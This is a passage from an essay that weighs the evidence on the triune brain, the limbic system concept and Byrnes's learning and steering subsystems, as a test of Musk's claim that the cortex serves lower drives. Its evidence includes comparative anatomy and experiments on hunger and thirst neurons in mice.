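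The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett makes a related argument from how embryos develop. In *Seven and a Half Lessons About the Brain* (2020), she explains that the brains of mammals, and probably other vertebrates, develop through the same sequence of stages, but the length of each stage varies by species. The stage that produces neurons for the cortex lasts longer in humans than in rats, so on her account humans developed a larger cortex without needing a new kind of part.

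Barrett also objects to the division of labour between the layers. Steffen and colleagues describe a proposal by Barrett and W. Kyle Simmons that several areas of cortex, including parts of the cingulate, predict what the body is about to need. Those areas send signals through the amygdala and hypothalamus to adjust hormones, the immune system and the automatic control of organs such as the heart. If Barrett and Simmons are right, some of the cortex regulates the body, a job MacLean assigned to the lower layers.

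### What birds and reptiles have instead

Birds challenge the idea that intelligence depended on the evolution of the mammalian neocortex. Some birds make tools, and some learn local dialects of song, yet a bird's forebrain has clumps of neurons where a mammal's neocortex has six thin sheets of cells. (These sheets are unrelated to MacLean's three layers.) Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts that anatomists a century ago took this difference as a sign that much of what birds do is reflex.

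In mammals, the pallium, the upper region of the forebrain, produces the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. Researchers still argue over how to divide it. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes one common scheme, with four divisions that mammals, birds and reptiles share. One division becomes the hippocampus in mammals and has a counterpart in birds and reptiles. Loonen writes in *Birds may represent a useful animal model for studying human mental disorders* that the amygdala and the lower part of the basal ganglia look reasonably similar in birds and mammals, although few studies have compared them directly in fine detail. The upper part of the basal ganglia also matches in much of its chemistry and wiring, according to *Adult Striatal Neurogenesis*.

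Most of the "old mammalian" brain therefore seems to be older than mammals. MacLean partly conceded this when he later divided the limbic system into three parts and identified only the newest, centred on the cingulate cortex, as having no clear counterpart in reptiles.

In February 2025 *Science* published new comparisons of these forebrains. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied chicks, geckos and mice. All three animals process what they see and hear through a similar chain of neurons in the pallium. The first neurons receive signals from the thalamus, the next combine them, and the last send the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers asked whether the animals had inherited this chain from their common ancestor or evolved it separately.

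Researchers injected chick embryos with a chemical that cells take up while copying their DNA, which marks the neurons forming at that moment. They did this at three ages to work out the order in which the chick's circuit forms, then compared it with the order in mice. In one large region of the chick's forebrain, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in the mouse neocortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse join the middle of the circuit, but in that region of the chick's forebrain the last ones do not become part of it. Geckos have two such circuits, one that develops like the mouse's and one that develops like the chick's.

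The circuits also develop from different parts of the embryo's pallium. The mouse neocortex comes from the upper part, but the chick region comes from a lower part, which in mammals mostly becomes part of the amygdala and the cortex that handles smell. Birds therefore do some of their most sophisticated visual processing in a region that shares its embryonic origin with part of the mammalian limbic system. This is hard to reconcile with a scheme in which evolution keeps emotion in one layer and intelligence in the layer above.

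Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also measured which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, were similar across the species, but most excitatory neurons, which carry the signal through the circuit, had diverged. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals had evolved similar sensory circuits independently.

Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. They also found that most inhibitory neurons matched, as did the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, which is one more sign that this limbic structure is older than mammals. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had mostly diverged, but the team was surprised to find that neurons in one part of the bird forebrain resembled those in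 the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. AlphaGalileo's *Complex Evolution* quotes Zaremba as saying that the two probably have a common origin. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues noticed the same resemblance, but they still think the circuits as a whole evolved separately.

Critics of MacLean can overstate their case. If mammals evolved their sensory circuits independently, then those circuits are new, and the "neo" in "neocortex" is reasonable. But the circuits developed from a region of the pallium that the ancestors of mammals already had.

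The supposedly older parts of the brain kept changing as well. *The proto-cortical amygdala* describes a theory that one group of nuclei in the amygdala had to grow as the neocortex grew, because it was receiving more information from the neocortex, and that the connections between them strengthened in both directions. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports that the human brainstem, which keeps us breathing, contains clusters of neurons that other species do not seem to have.

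### What the model's defenders have kept

MacLean still has admirers, mostly clinicians and emotion researchers. At a symposium in his honour in 2002, the psychiatrist Detlev Ploog, who had worked with him in the 1950s, called the triune brain the most useful concept for connecting evolutionary psychiatry with neuroscience and the social sciences. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in rats and other animals, wrote the foreword to a collection of essays defending MacLean's work. Panksepp thought basic emotions arise in subcortical circuits that people share with other mammals, and regarded the three layers as a helpful simplification.

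Wiest (2012), in *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*, shows how psychiatrists use the triune brain model. In animals that live in groups, a defeated animal may behave submissively, which helps keep the peace. Some evolutionary psychiatrists think that depression in humans is a misplaced form of the same behaviour. Wiest acknowledges complaints that the model is too simple and doesn't fit current evolutionary theory. The psychiatric idea could be true even if the brain didn't evolve in layers, since it only requires that humans and other animals inherited some of the same responses.

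*What can other animals tell us about human social cognition?* also calls the model overly simplistic, but keeps part of MacLean's house analogy. It compares the brain to an old apartment building that was first heated by fireplaces. The owners later ran steam pipes up the chimneys, and then electrical wiring along the pipes. Each new system depends on the old ones being sound. This claim is more careful than MacLean's because it concerns new functions that reuse old structures and doesn't require a whole new brain on top. It is also compatible with the brain having evolved in steps. *Five Breakthroughs*, for example, describes brain evolution from the first animals with a left and right side to humans as a series of ordered modifications.

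The more careful defenders have therefore given up the idea that the brain is literally stacked in layers, each with a separate mind. They still claim that drives and basic emotions depend heavily on structures below the neocortex, and that much of this machinery is ancient and shared with other animals. *Moral engine model*, a paper about moral injury, keeps more of the original theory. It adds a fourth level for fish and renames the set the Shark, Dragon, Wolf and Angel Brains. The labels are meant to help explain the brain to patients and the public, but the paper still presents the levels as ones that evolved in vertebrates and persist in humans. This simplification may well help a frightened patient understand a panic attack, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a new layer would do.

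### Whether the cortex is a precedent

As far as anyone can tell, there was never an animal with a finished limbic brain and no cortex, as MacLean's order of events requires. Musk's argument would be stronger if there had been, because a more capable cortex would then have been added to an older brain and, if Musk is right about which part is in charge, come under its control. A digital layer would be the next addition. But the ancestors of mammals had a pallium, a hypothalamus and basal ganglia together, and the parts changed together. In each generation, an animal whose pallium did not respond to hunger would have been less likely to leave offspring. Whatever fits our cortex to our drives has had hundreds of millions of years to develop on both sides of the connection, while an engineer who attached a computer to an adult brain would start without any such shared history.

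Musk could still point to the features of the neocortex that are new in mammals, which do show that a brain can gain a lot of intelligence and stay in working order. But these features appeared in tissue that was already connected to the rest of the brain, through small changes that natural selection could reject one at a time. They are a closer precedent for Kurzweil's extra neocortex than for a separately designed superintelligence, but not a very close precedent for either.

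Whether drives direct human thought does not depend on which part of the brain evolved first, just as a thermostat can control a boiler whichever was installed first. Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into parts that learn and parts that steer does not depend on MacLean's chronology either. Salon lists Musk's remark that the lower brain is the "boss" among recent uses of the lizard-brain metaphor, but adds that he was not necessarily wrong about his larger point. Testing that point requires studying how the hypothalamus and its neighbours act on the cortex in a living brain.

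## Whether there is a limbic system

Musk's comparison assumes that the limbic system is a distinct thing for the cortex to serve. Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about whether the limbic system is a real unit of the brain or a traditional label for parts that do different jobs. Paul Broca, who made the word "limbic" famous, used it for a part of the cortex, so Musk's distinction between the two doesn't fit Broca's usage.

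### From Broca's lobe to MacLean's system

In 1664 the physician Thomas Willis used the Latin word *limbus*, meaning "border", for the rim of cortex around the top of the brainstem. Broca, a French surgeon and anatomist, described a "great limbic lobe" in 1878 and held that all mammals had one. Its parts are the cingulate cortex, the hippocampus and some neighbouring folds on the inner face of each hemisphere (Bubb, Kinnavane and Aggleton, 2017, *Hippocampal–diencephalic–cingulate networks for memory and emotion*). Broca thought the lobe dealt mainly with smell, but suspected that it did other things too (Rolls, 2013, *Limbic systems for emotion and for memory, but no single limbic system*).

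Pessoa and Hof (2015), in *From Paul Broca's great limbic lobe to the limbic system*, say Broca's idea had a huge impact on neuroscience. But the theory that emotions arise in limbic structures came from Papez's 1937 paper, which influenced MacLean. According to *The Limbic Brain*, Papez relied on evidence from patients, comparative anatomy and experiments in which researchers cut or electrically stimulated the brain, and did not draw directly on Broca's speculations about emotion.

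Papez proposed a loop in which signals pass from the hippocampus to the mammillary bodies, two small bumps at the base of the hypothalamus, then to the front of the thalamus, then to the cingulate cortex, and back to the hippocampus. A thought could start an emotion by entering the loop at the hippocampus, and a bodily sensation could start one by entering at the hypothalamus. Papez believed that people felt the emotion when the signals reached the cingulate cortex. Some of his evidence came from rabies, which causes anxiety, rage and terror and seemed to attack the hippocampus in particular.

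In 1948 Paul Yakovlev suggested a different network for emotion. It consisted of the amygdala, the front of the temporal lobe, the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes, and the insula, a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain. MacLean combined the two proposals. By 1952 his limbic system included Broca's lobe, the amygdala, the hypothalamus and other subcortical structures connected to them.

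MacLean also had an evolutionary reason for grouping them, which LeDoux (2000) reconstructs in *Emotion Circuits in the Brain*. Anatomists of the time believed that only mammals had a neocortex. Mammals are also especially good at reasoning, so it seemed to follow that the neocortex did the reasoning and that emotion came from the older kinds of cortex and the structures beneath them.

### Objections to the concept

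Other anatomists soon added parts of the midbrain and even some regions of neocortex to the limbic system, which LeDoux calls "a moving target". He writes that after half a century of debate, there were still no agreed criteria for deciding what belongs to it.

In *Criticisms of the limbic system concept*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett explains why it is so hard to find criteria for which regions are limbic. If connections to other limbic regions were enough, the whole brain could qualify. The regions usually included don't share an arrangement of neurons either, since they include dense clumps, simple sheets and more complex sheets. Regulating the body doesn't set them apart, because animals also use their senses, memories and muscles for that. Barrett quotes Kötter and Meyer, who reviewed the evidence in 1992 and called the limbic system "a non-empirical explanatory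 concept for poorly understood brain functions".

LeDoux gives an example of how such a vague concept survives. Researchers attribute activity in a limbic area to emotion when it occurs during an emotional task. When the same area becomes active during a reasoning task, they often assume that the task had an emotional undertone, so no result could count against the theory.

In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, HM, who had lost much of the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides of his brain in an operation for epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but according to Barrett he had no deficit in emotion or feeling. The case was an early problem for MacLean, who had thought the hippocampus too primitive in structure to contribute much to intellectual work. Bubb and colleagues have since linked all the main stations of Papez's loop to memory. They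 also show that it is not a simple loop, because many connections run in both directions and some run from the hippocampus to the front of the thalamus without passing through the mammillary bodies.

The limbic system and the cortex also overlap well beyond the cingulate, since most of Yakovlev's network was cortex too. The insula, for example, responds to sensations from inside the body, such as a churning stomach. If a woman feels nauseous and plans the quickest way home, her prefrontal cortex may well be working on a problem that her insula registered, but both regions are cortex, so this isn't a case of a clever cortex serving something simpler beneath it.

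Emotion also involves more of the brain than MacLean's system. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015) pooled 148 brain-imaging studies, with 2,159 participants, that had tried to evoke fear, anger, disgust, sadness or happiness, often with pictures or faces. The team modelled where activity tends to peak during each emotion, then used the model to identify the emotion in studies they had held back. It was right 66 percent of the time on average, from 43 percent for anger to 86 percent for fear, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The amygdala, the cingulate cortex and other limbic regions were likely to be active in all five emotions, but the emotions differed in their patterns of activity across the whole brain, including much of the neocortex.

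Wager and colleagues conclude that no single region or system contains an emotion, and that theories placing emotion mainly below the cortex are wrong. Their evidence is weaker against the idea that drives start in deep structures. Scanners have trouble distinguishing parts of the hypothalamus because it is very small, and a map of activity doesn't show where the activity began. If a circuit in the brainstem set off a panic, the cortex would also be active as the person looked for a way out.

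In *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, Luiz Pessoa argues that brain regions do not specialise in either emotion or thinking, and that both kinds of behaviour come from networks whose members can change roles. *Neural Field Continuum Limits and the Structure–Function Partitioning of Cognitive–Emotional Brain Networks* accepts this as broadly accurate, but criticises Pessoa for offering little insight into how such networks operate or how to measure them. If Pessoa is right, Musk has divided the brain in the wrong place. But some parts of a network can still influence its overall behaviour much more than others do.

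### Attempts to save it

Some researchers have kept the name "limbic system" but changed what it covers. Catani and Dell'Acqua (2013), in *A revised limbic system model for memory, emotion and behaviour*, describe three networks. The first handles memory and navigation. The second connects the amygdala to the orbitofrontal cortex and parts of the temporal lobe, and combines emotion and bodily sensations with general knowledge. The third is active when people recall their own past or think about themselves. They treat the three as one system because the networks share several cortical hubs, and because the model fits both brain scans and the symptoms of patients with limbic damage.

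Rolls concludes from similar evidence that there is no single limbic system. He separates a system for emotion, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the front of the cingulate cortex, from a system for memory centred on the hippocampus. The two systems also compute differently. The emotional system learns one-way associations, for example that the sight of a peach predicts a sweet taste. The hippocampus links the parts of an event to one another, so any one part, such as a smell, can bring back the whole memory. Emotion enters the memory system only as one of these parts.

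The disagreement is partly about words, since Catani and Dell'Acqua also separate memory from emotion. Neither model fits Musk's simple picture of a cortex that serves a separate limbic system. The revised limbic system includes a network for introspection, which he would surely assign to the cortex, and the most important part of Rolls's emotional system is cortex. In *Human amygdala compared to orbitofrontal cortex connectivity and emotion* (2023), Rolls goes further and proposes that the human amygdala mainly produces bodily and conditioned reactions, while the orbitofrontal cortex is responsible for the emotions that people report.

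LeDoux recommends giving up the idea of a limbic system and tracing one circuit at a time, as he and others did with fear. A rat hears a tone and then gets a shock to its feet. After a few pairings, and often after just one, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and raises its blood pressure. Researchers found that the sound reaches one part of the amygdala from the thalamus or the auditory cortex, and that another part of the amygdala sends signals to the brainstem, which produces the reactions. Some limbic areas take part, but LeDoux says nobody could have used MacLean's theory to predict which ones. He would keep MacLean's ideas that emotions involve fairly primitive circuits common to all mammals, and that thinking may use other circuits and sometimes work independently of them. Those two ideas are close to what Musk needs for his analogy, and they don't depend on there being a limbic system.

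### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain by whether each part has to learn its job. He says that a part "learns from scratch" if its output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through experience. An empty memory would count, and so would an artificial neural network with random settings. Byrnes thinks that the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia learn from scratch. He calls these parts, which make up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, the learning subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. It contains innate reactions and drives, and it sends the signals that train the learning subsystem.

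Byrnes thinks human and squirrel cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms, but that a human brainstem might reward gaining status while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn. In his account, the two animals therefore end up with very different skills over a lifetime. He compares this to a program that masters chess or Go depending on which game its programmers reward it for winning.

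The steering subsystem can also act alone. For example, mice have an innate circuit that makes them run when it detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that this circuit could not rely on the visual cortex. The cortex forms its categories after birth, so genes cannot specify which of its neurons will represent a dark shape. The brainstem therefore needs its own simple visual system, and the superior colliculus is that system.

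This makes it hard to explain how a scientist can feel ashamed of a mistake she made in front of a colleague she admires, since nothing in her hypothalamus represents science or colleagues. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone describes Byrnes's proposal that the learning subsystem contains many circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem from whatever the person is thinking. Laughter may begin as an innate response to a slight danger in a safe setting, as when a parent tickles a baby. As the child grows, the predictions become more sophisticated, until a joke can set off the same response.

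Byrnes agrees with the critics that the triune brain is "rubbish", but admits that his own division resembles it. He names Musk among the people who describe two subsystems in a similar way, and objects only that they use MacLean's idea of old and new brains. His own theory does not depend on one subsystem being newer than the other. He believes that the earliest vertebrates had simpler versions of both half a billion years ago, and that even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body, related to our cortex. The learning subsystem has grown much more in some animals than in others. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex and the structures that learn alongside it, makes up 22 percent of a frog's brain, 51 percent of a chicken's, 79 percent of a chimpanzee's and 87 percent of a human's.

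Byrnes would be wrong if the cortex turned out to contain a great deal of innate knowledge, or if the hypothalamus and brainstem did not train it. His boundary also runs straight through the old limbic system:

| Structure | Broca (1878) | Papez (1937) | MacLean (1952) | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cingulate cortex | Limbic lobe | In the loop | Limbic system | Learning |
| Hippocampus | Limbic lobe | In the loop | Limbic system | Learning |
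| Amygdala | Left out | Left out | Limbic system | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Left out | In the loop | Limbic system | Steering |
| Brainstem | Left out | Left out | Left out | Steering |

On Byrnes's account, then, most of the limbic system is on the same side as the cortex and gets its training from elsewhere. Only the hypothalamus is on the opposite side, where Musk's analogy requires the limbic system to be. The traditional scheme did not always treat hunger and thirst as limbic either. In *Limbic system concept*, another note to her book, Barrett writes that supporters of the concept assigned hunger and thirst to supposedly reptilian circuits in the brainstem.

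Byrnes's steering subsystem also has a wider range of motives than the hunger, anger and lust that Musk mentions. It includes curiosity and the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. Byrnes would probably say that even the wish to relieve suffering, which Fridman raised with Musk, comes from innate drives, although a person needs a cortex to understand what a famine is.

### What the neurons suggest

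In February 2026, Chen and Macosko of the Broad Institute offered support for Byrnes from a count of the brain's neuron types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* reviews recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sorted millions of individual cells into thousands of types by measuring which genes were active in each. The greatest variety was deep in the brain, in the hypothalamus, thalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a part of the basal ganglia). Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied region because it handles the most complex thought, and one had estimated in 2004 that it might contain as many as 1,000 types.

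Chen and Macosko then compared the number of neurons in each region with the number of neuron types. They describe the relationship as a power law, in which the number of types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, a region with a hundred times as many neurons would have ten times as many types, and with an exponent of 1.2 it would have about 250 times as many. They report an exponent below 1 in the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, so bigger regions there mostly contain more neurons of the same types. They report an exponent above 1 in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, where the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons.

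Chen and Macosko explain the difference with Byrnes's theory. A general learning system can improve by adding more of the same units, much as engineers improve a language model by making it larger, but innate behaviour needs special circuits for each task. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles in the head to contract in the right order while the animal is not breathing in. Such circuits have to evolve one by one, and Chen and Macosko think this is why the deep regions need so many kinds of cell.

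Byrnes's theory predicts this pattern, but so do other theories. If the hypothalamus and brainstem do many separate jobs, such as controlling breathing, sleep and temperature, we would expect to find many types of neuron there. The count doesn't show that these regions train the cortex. The atlases are of mice, and a human cortex might differ in ways that matter for human aims. The thalamus also complicates the argument, because it has a great variety of neurons but isn't on Chen and Macosko's list of steering regions.

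The preprint also isn't independent support for Byrnes. Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea and for help during the writing. Marblestone, whom they also thank, had already cited a 2023 mouse atlas by Chen's group as evidence for the theory, and the preprint draws on the same work. The atlases are solid and were not designed to test Byrnes's theory, so the variety of deep neurons is probably real, but it is still unclear what that variety means.

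### Whether the cortex starts out empty

Byrnes's boldest assumption is that the cortex learns from scratch. In its favour, the cortex has a similar structure throughout, even though different areas handle sight and language. Chen and Macosko infer that what an area does depends mostly on the signals it receives. Marblestone is also sympathetic, but warns that the theory is "far from validated in its details".

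A similar structure doesn't prove that the cortex starts out empty. Two laptops with identical chips can leave the factory with different software, and evolution could likewise have changed how cortical neurons connect without producing new types of neuron. Some developmental psychologists, including Elizabeth Spelke, argue that babies are born with basic knowledge of objects, numbers and other people. If any of that knowledge is in the cortex, the cortex doesn't start out empty. Byrnes can answer this objection in some cases. For instance, he attributes newborns' tendency to look longer at faces to a brainstem mechanism that directs their attention before the cortex has learned to recognize faces.

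Rolls agrees with Byrnes that genes mostly specify goals, such as sweet tastes and freedom from pain, and leave animals to learn how to reach them. But he says that in humans and monkeys, the orbitofrontal cortex helps to compute how rewarding these things are, even when they are rewarding without any learning. If someone eats one food until she is full, her orbitofrontal cortex responds less to that food, while the main taste area of her cortex responds to the flavour as before. Byrnes could say that the orbitofrontal cortex has learned to predict what the hypothalamus and brainstem will reward. Rolls's evidence shows that the cortex represents value, but not whether the value originates there.

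Byrnes concedes that the boundary is partly a matter of labels. Signals from the cortex feed into the calculation of reward, and if a connection from the cortex to the brainstem does something important, it could belong to either side. He says that in the examples he has seen, it made more sense to group such circuits with the brainstem and hypothalamus.

### A version that experiments could test

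"The cortex serves the limbic system" is too vague for any experiment to refute, because nobody can say what the limbic system includes. A clearer version is that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the drives and rewards from which the cortex ultimately gets its aims. In this claim, which one might call cortical servitude, "serve" refers to the cortex's aims, and training is one of the ways the cortex acquires them.

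Experiments could count against the idea that regions below the cortex supply an animal's drives and train its cortex to serve them. If switching particular neurons in the hypothalamus on and off did not change what an animal sought, those neurons would not be supplying the drive. If an animal still learned to pursue food as well as ever after its cortex stopped receiving reward signals from below, training by those signals would not be what fits its cortex to its needs.

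The claim that the cortex has no innate aims of its own is the hardest part to establish. A circuit in the orbitofrontal cortex that made certain tastes or faces rewarding before any signal from lower brain regions had trained it would be a clear exception. If there were enough such exceptions, Musk could say only that the cortex serves the hypothalamus and brainstem in some things, such as finding food, and pursues its own aims in others.

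## How hunger, thirst and other drives steer the cortex

Hunger is the easiest drive to test, because neuroscientists can now switch it on in a mouse that has already eaten. They use a technique called optogenetics, in which a virus gives one kind of neuron a light-sensitive protein and blue light from a brain implant makes those neurons fire. This lets them turn a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus on and off and see whether the animal's aims change.

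### Hunger on demand

In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) tested two neighboring kinds of neuron in the hypothalamus. AGRP neurons, named after a protein they release, promote eating, while POMC neurons reduce it. When light activated just 800 AGRP neurons, mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. They ate more when more of the neurons responded to light and when the pulses came faster.

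According to HHMI, the American research institute where the team worked, the mice ate about 20 times as much in an hour as control mice did. They did so even in the morning, when mice usually rest, and stopped as soon as the light went off. Activating POMC neurons for a day cut food intake by nearly 40 percent and body weight by 7 percent.

The stimulation made the mice eat, not drink, even though they had no training and had never experienced it before. The AGRP neurons therefore do something more specific than rousing the animal, and more complex than triggering a reflex such as swallowing. Krashes and Koda (2011) got a similar result by activating the neurons with a drug, and found that inhibiting them made hungry mice eat less. Siemian and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to the feeling of hunger by training mice to report whether they were fasting or full. Activating AGRP neurons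 made full mice report that they were short of food.

Other researchers then found that a hungry mouse's AGRP neurons go quiet within seconds of the animal seeing or smelling food, often before it takes a bite. This was hard to reconcile with the earlier results, because if eating depended on these neurons staying active, a mouse would lose its appetite just as the meal began. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, stimulated the neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then provided food after the stimulation ended. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect was only modestly smaller when the food was delayed by half an hour.

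Chen's team had taught the same mice to press a lever for food pellets, with each pellet requiring more presses than the last. After an hour of stimulation, the mice pressed the working lever 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times. The team concluded that hunger neurons make food more rewarding for some time afterwards, so the neurons don't have to fire throughout the meal.

Thirst seems to work differently. In the same study, mice licked a water spout 508 times while light activated their thirst neurons, compared with 3 times for controls, but an hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on later drinking. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* reports that mice found the activation of another group of thirst neurons so unpleasant that they would press a lever to pause it. Chen's team, by contrast, found that mice would work to have their hunger neurons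 activated. Hunger may therefore steer an animal by making food more attractive, and thirst by creating an unpleasant state that the animal tries to end.

These experiments show that neurons in and near the hypothalamus can give a mouse a goal, but not that the goal guides the cortex. A mouse might be able to find and eat food using only the circuits below the cortex.

### How hunger changes the response to a picture

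In *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex*, Livneh and colleagues (2017) looked for the effect of hunger in the cortex. They used a tiny prism to observe individual neurons in the insula, which responds to sensations from inside the body, while mice looked at visual cues they had learned to associate with food.

Lab Manager's *Scientists Reveal a Key Link between Brain Circuits Governing Hunger and Cravings* describes an experiment in which a picture that signaled food activated a particular group of neurons in the insular cortex of hungry mice. The mice needed these neurons to act on the cue, and the neurons stopped responding once the mice were full. When the researchers activated AGRP neurons, which are hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, the full mice began to seek food again and the insula's pattern of responses to the cue returned. The picture was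 the same throughout, so the hunger neurons had changed how the cortex responded to it.

A follow-up study by Livneh, Sugden and colleagues found a limit to this influence. Between cues, the insula's ongoing activity tracked the body's gradual recovery as hungry mice ate and thirsty mice drank. When the hypothalamus drove artificial hunger or thirst in sated mice, they responded to the cues and sought food or water again, but the insula's ongoing activity still matched their bodies' real state.

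Some evidence suggests that hunger affects the human insula too. *Separating Subjective from Objective Food Value in the Human Insula* reports recordings from electrodes in the brains of eight people with epilepsy as they looked at pictures of food. The insula responded more strongly if the person was full between 150 and 250 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and more strongly if the person was hungry between 350 and 450 milliseconds after. The study is very small and cannot show whether the difference began in the hypothalamus.

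### Thirst across the whole brain

The broadest evidence comes from Allen, Chen and colleagues, in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019). They recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice, using thin probes that can record hundreds of neurons at a time. On each trial, a thirsty mouse smelled one of two odours, and it could get water by licking a spout after one odour but not the other. The mice drank enough to stop responding after about 226 trials, and the researchers then ran about 78 more with the same odours.

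In thirsty mice, the odour that signalled water set off activity in the regions that process smell within about 150 milliseconds, and in every recorded region within about 300. The first lick came at around 860 milliseconds. When the mice were no longer thirsty, the same odour caused only a brief response. In much of the brain, the researchers could then barely tell from the neurons' activity which of the two odours the mouse had smelled, although activity in the smell regions still differed clearly between them.

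Thirst also changed the brain, including the cortex, before any odour arrived and the mouse had to decide how to respond. About 35 percent of the neurons, spread across every region, fired at a different resting rate when the mouse was thirsty. Some of that difference may reflect how alert or restless a thirsty mouse is, rather than thirst itself.

Allen and colleagues tested whether thirst neurons could produce this state by using light to activate them in seven mice that had drunk their fill. These neurons were in the subfornical organ, a small structure that monitors the blood and sends signals to the hypothalamus. The mice started licking for water again. The stimulation raised activity in 67 percent of the neurons whose resting activity had fallen as the mice drank, and lowered it in 71 percent of those whose activity had risen. When the light went off, the mice's behavior and brain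 activity returned to the sated state.

The stimulation did not affect all of the cortex in the same way. The researchers trained a computer program to judge from each region's activity whether a mouse was thirsty. During the stimulation, the program classified the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the motor cortex as thirsty. It classified the medial prefrontal cortex and the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain, as sated, although the mice still drank. Allen's team suggests that these two regions had access to memories of recent drinking.

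The program also classified activity in the front part of the insula as thirsty, which seems to conflict with the finding that artificial thirst did not change the insula's ongoing activity. The two teams may have recorded from different parts of the insula, and Allen's team had at most two usable recordings there.

In people, researchers have to rely on brain scans and statistics. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* (2022) proposes that a small area near the front of the hypothalamus detects the need for water and then influences the intention to drink through a chain of large cortical networks. This matches the results in mice, but the order of the chain comes from a statistical model of which activity accounts for which, rather than from an experiment that switched thirst on.

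### Life without a cortex

If drives arise below the cortex, they should survive without it. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews experiments in which researchers removed the whole cortex from rats. After recovering, the rats groomed, swam, climbed, played, ate and defended themselves, and both sexes could mate with normal partners. Females that had lost their cortex as newborns later raised pups, though they were somewhat deficient mothers. A casual visitor would not have noticed anything wrong with the rats in an ordinary cage. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy moved about with apparent purpose and could learn to use visual cues to choose turns in a simple maze.

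*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that rats without a neocortex often do normal things at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Young rats without a cortex chase and wrestle each other as often as usual and make all the usual moves, so the urge to play and the basic ability to do it don't depend on the cortex. But according to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, they need the cortex, especially the prefrontal part, to adjust their play to who the other rat is and what it is doing.

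Some children are born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills most of the space the cortex would normally occupy. According to a philosophy blog post, *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, these children sleep and wake, respond appropriately to some events around them, and express emotions and preferences. Merker argues that they are conscious. In Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*, he attributes a basic form of consciousness to the brainstem, which he says combines sensations with current goals and feelings to guide behaviour. If he is right, these children may need pain relief during surgery.

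A 2007 reply, *Consciousness is more than wakefulness*, objects that Merker's definition leaves out self-reflection, and that neither the children nor the rats do anything that seems to require it. This dispute has limited bearing on whether the cortex serves the limbic system, because a child who prefers one thing to another has something like an aim, whether or not she can reflect on it. But the children's abilities are very limited, and some of the children may have remnants of cortex that contribute to their behaviour.

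### What a missing part can prove

These cases don't show that the lower brain is the master and the cortex an optional servant, because a system that keeps working without one of its parts could have lost either a master or a servant. A restaurant can serve dinner without its owner, or manage for an evening without one of its waiters.

Merker makes a similar point about the superior colliculus, the brainstem's visual centre. He thinks it makes some of the final decisions about where an animal directs its attention, even though monkeys can still move their eyes to a target when it is damaged. He compares this to a well-organised army, which can keep functioning after it loses its commander. By the same reasoning, a rat's cortex could have been in command even if the rat still eats, plays and mates without it.

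Brain damage can also mislead researchers about what the missing part did. In the 1960s, James Sprague removed the visual areas from one side of a cat's cortex, and the cat stopped responding to anything in the opposite half of its view. When he then damaged the superior colliculus on the other side, the cat could again turn towards moving objects in that half. Losing the visual areas had upset the balance between the two sides of the brainstem, and this imbalance caused part of the blindness.

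Experiments that leave the cortex intact but damage or remove something beneath it are more informative than those that remove the cortex. In the late 1940s, researchers found that damaging certain groups of cells in the brainstem left animals drowsy or even comatose. The cortex therefore depends heavily on the brainstem, but the brainstem could keep it awake without supplying its aims. Removing neurons that drive hunger is a better test of where those aims come from. HHMI reports that mice engineered to lack these neurons, called AGRP neurons, starve even though they still have a cortex. Rats without a cortex still eat. Together, these results are good evidence that the aim of eating comes from below the cortex, at least in rodents, but they don't show which system prevails when the two conflict.

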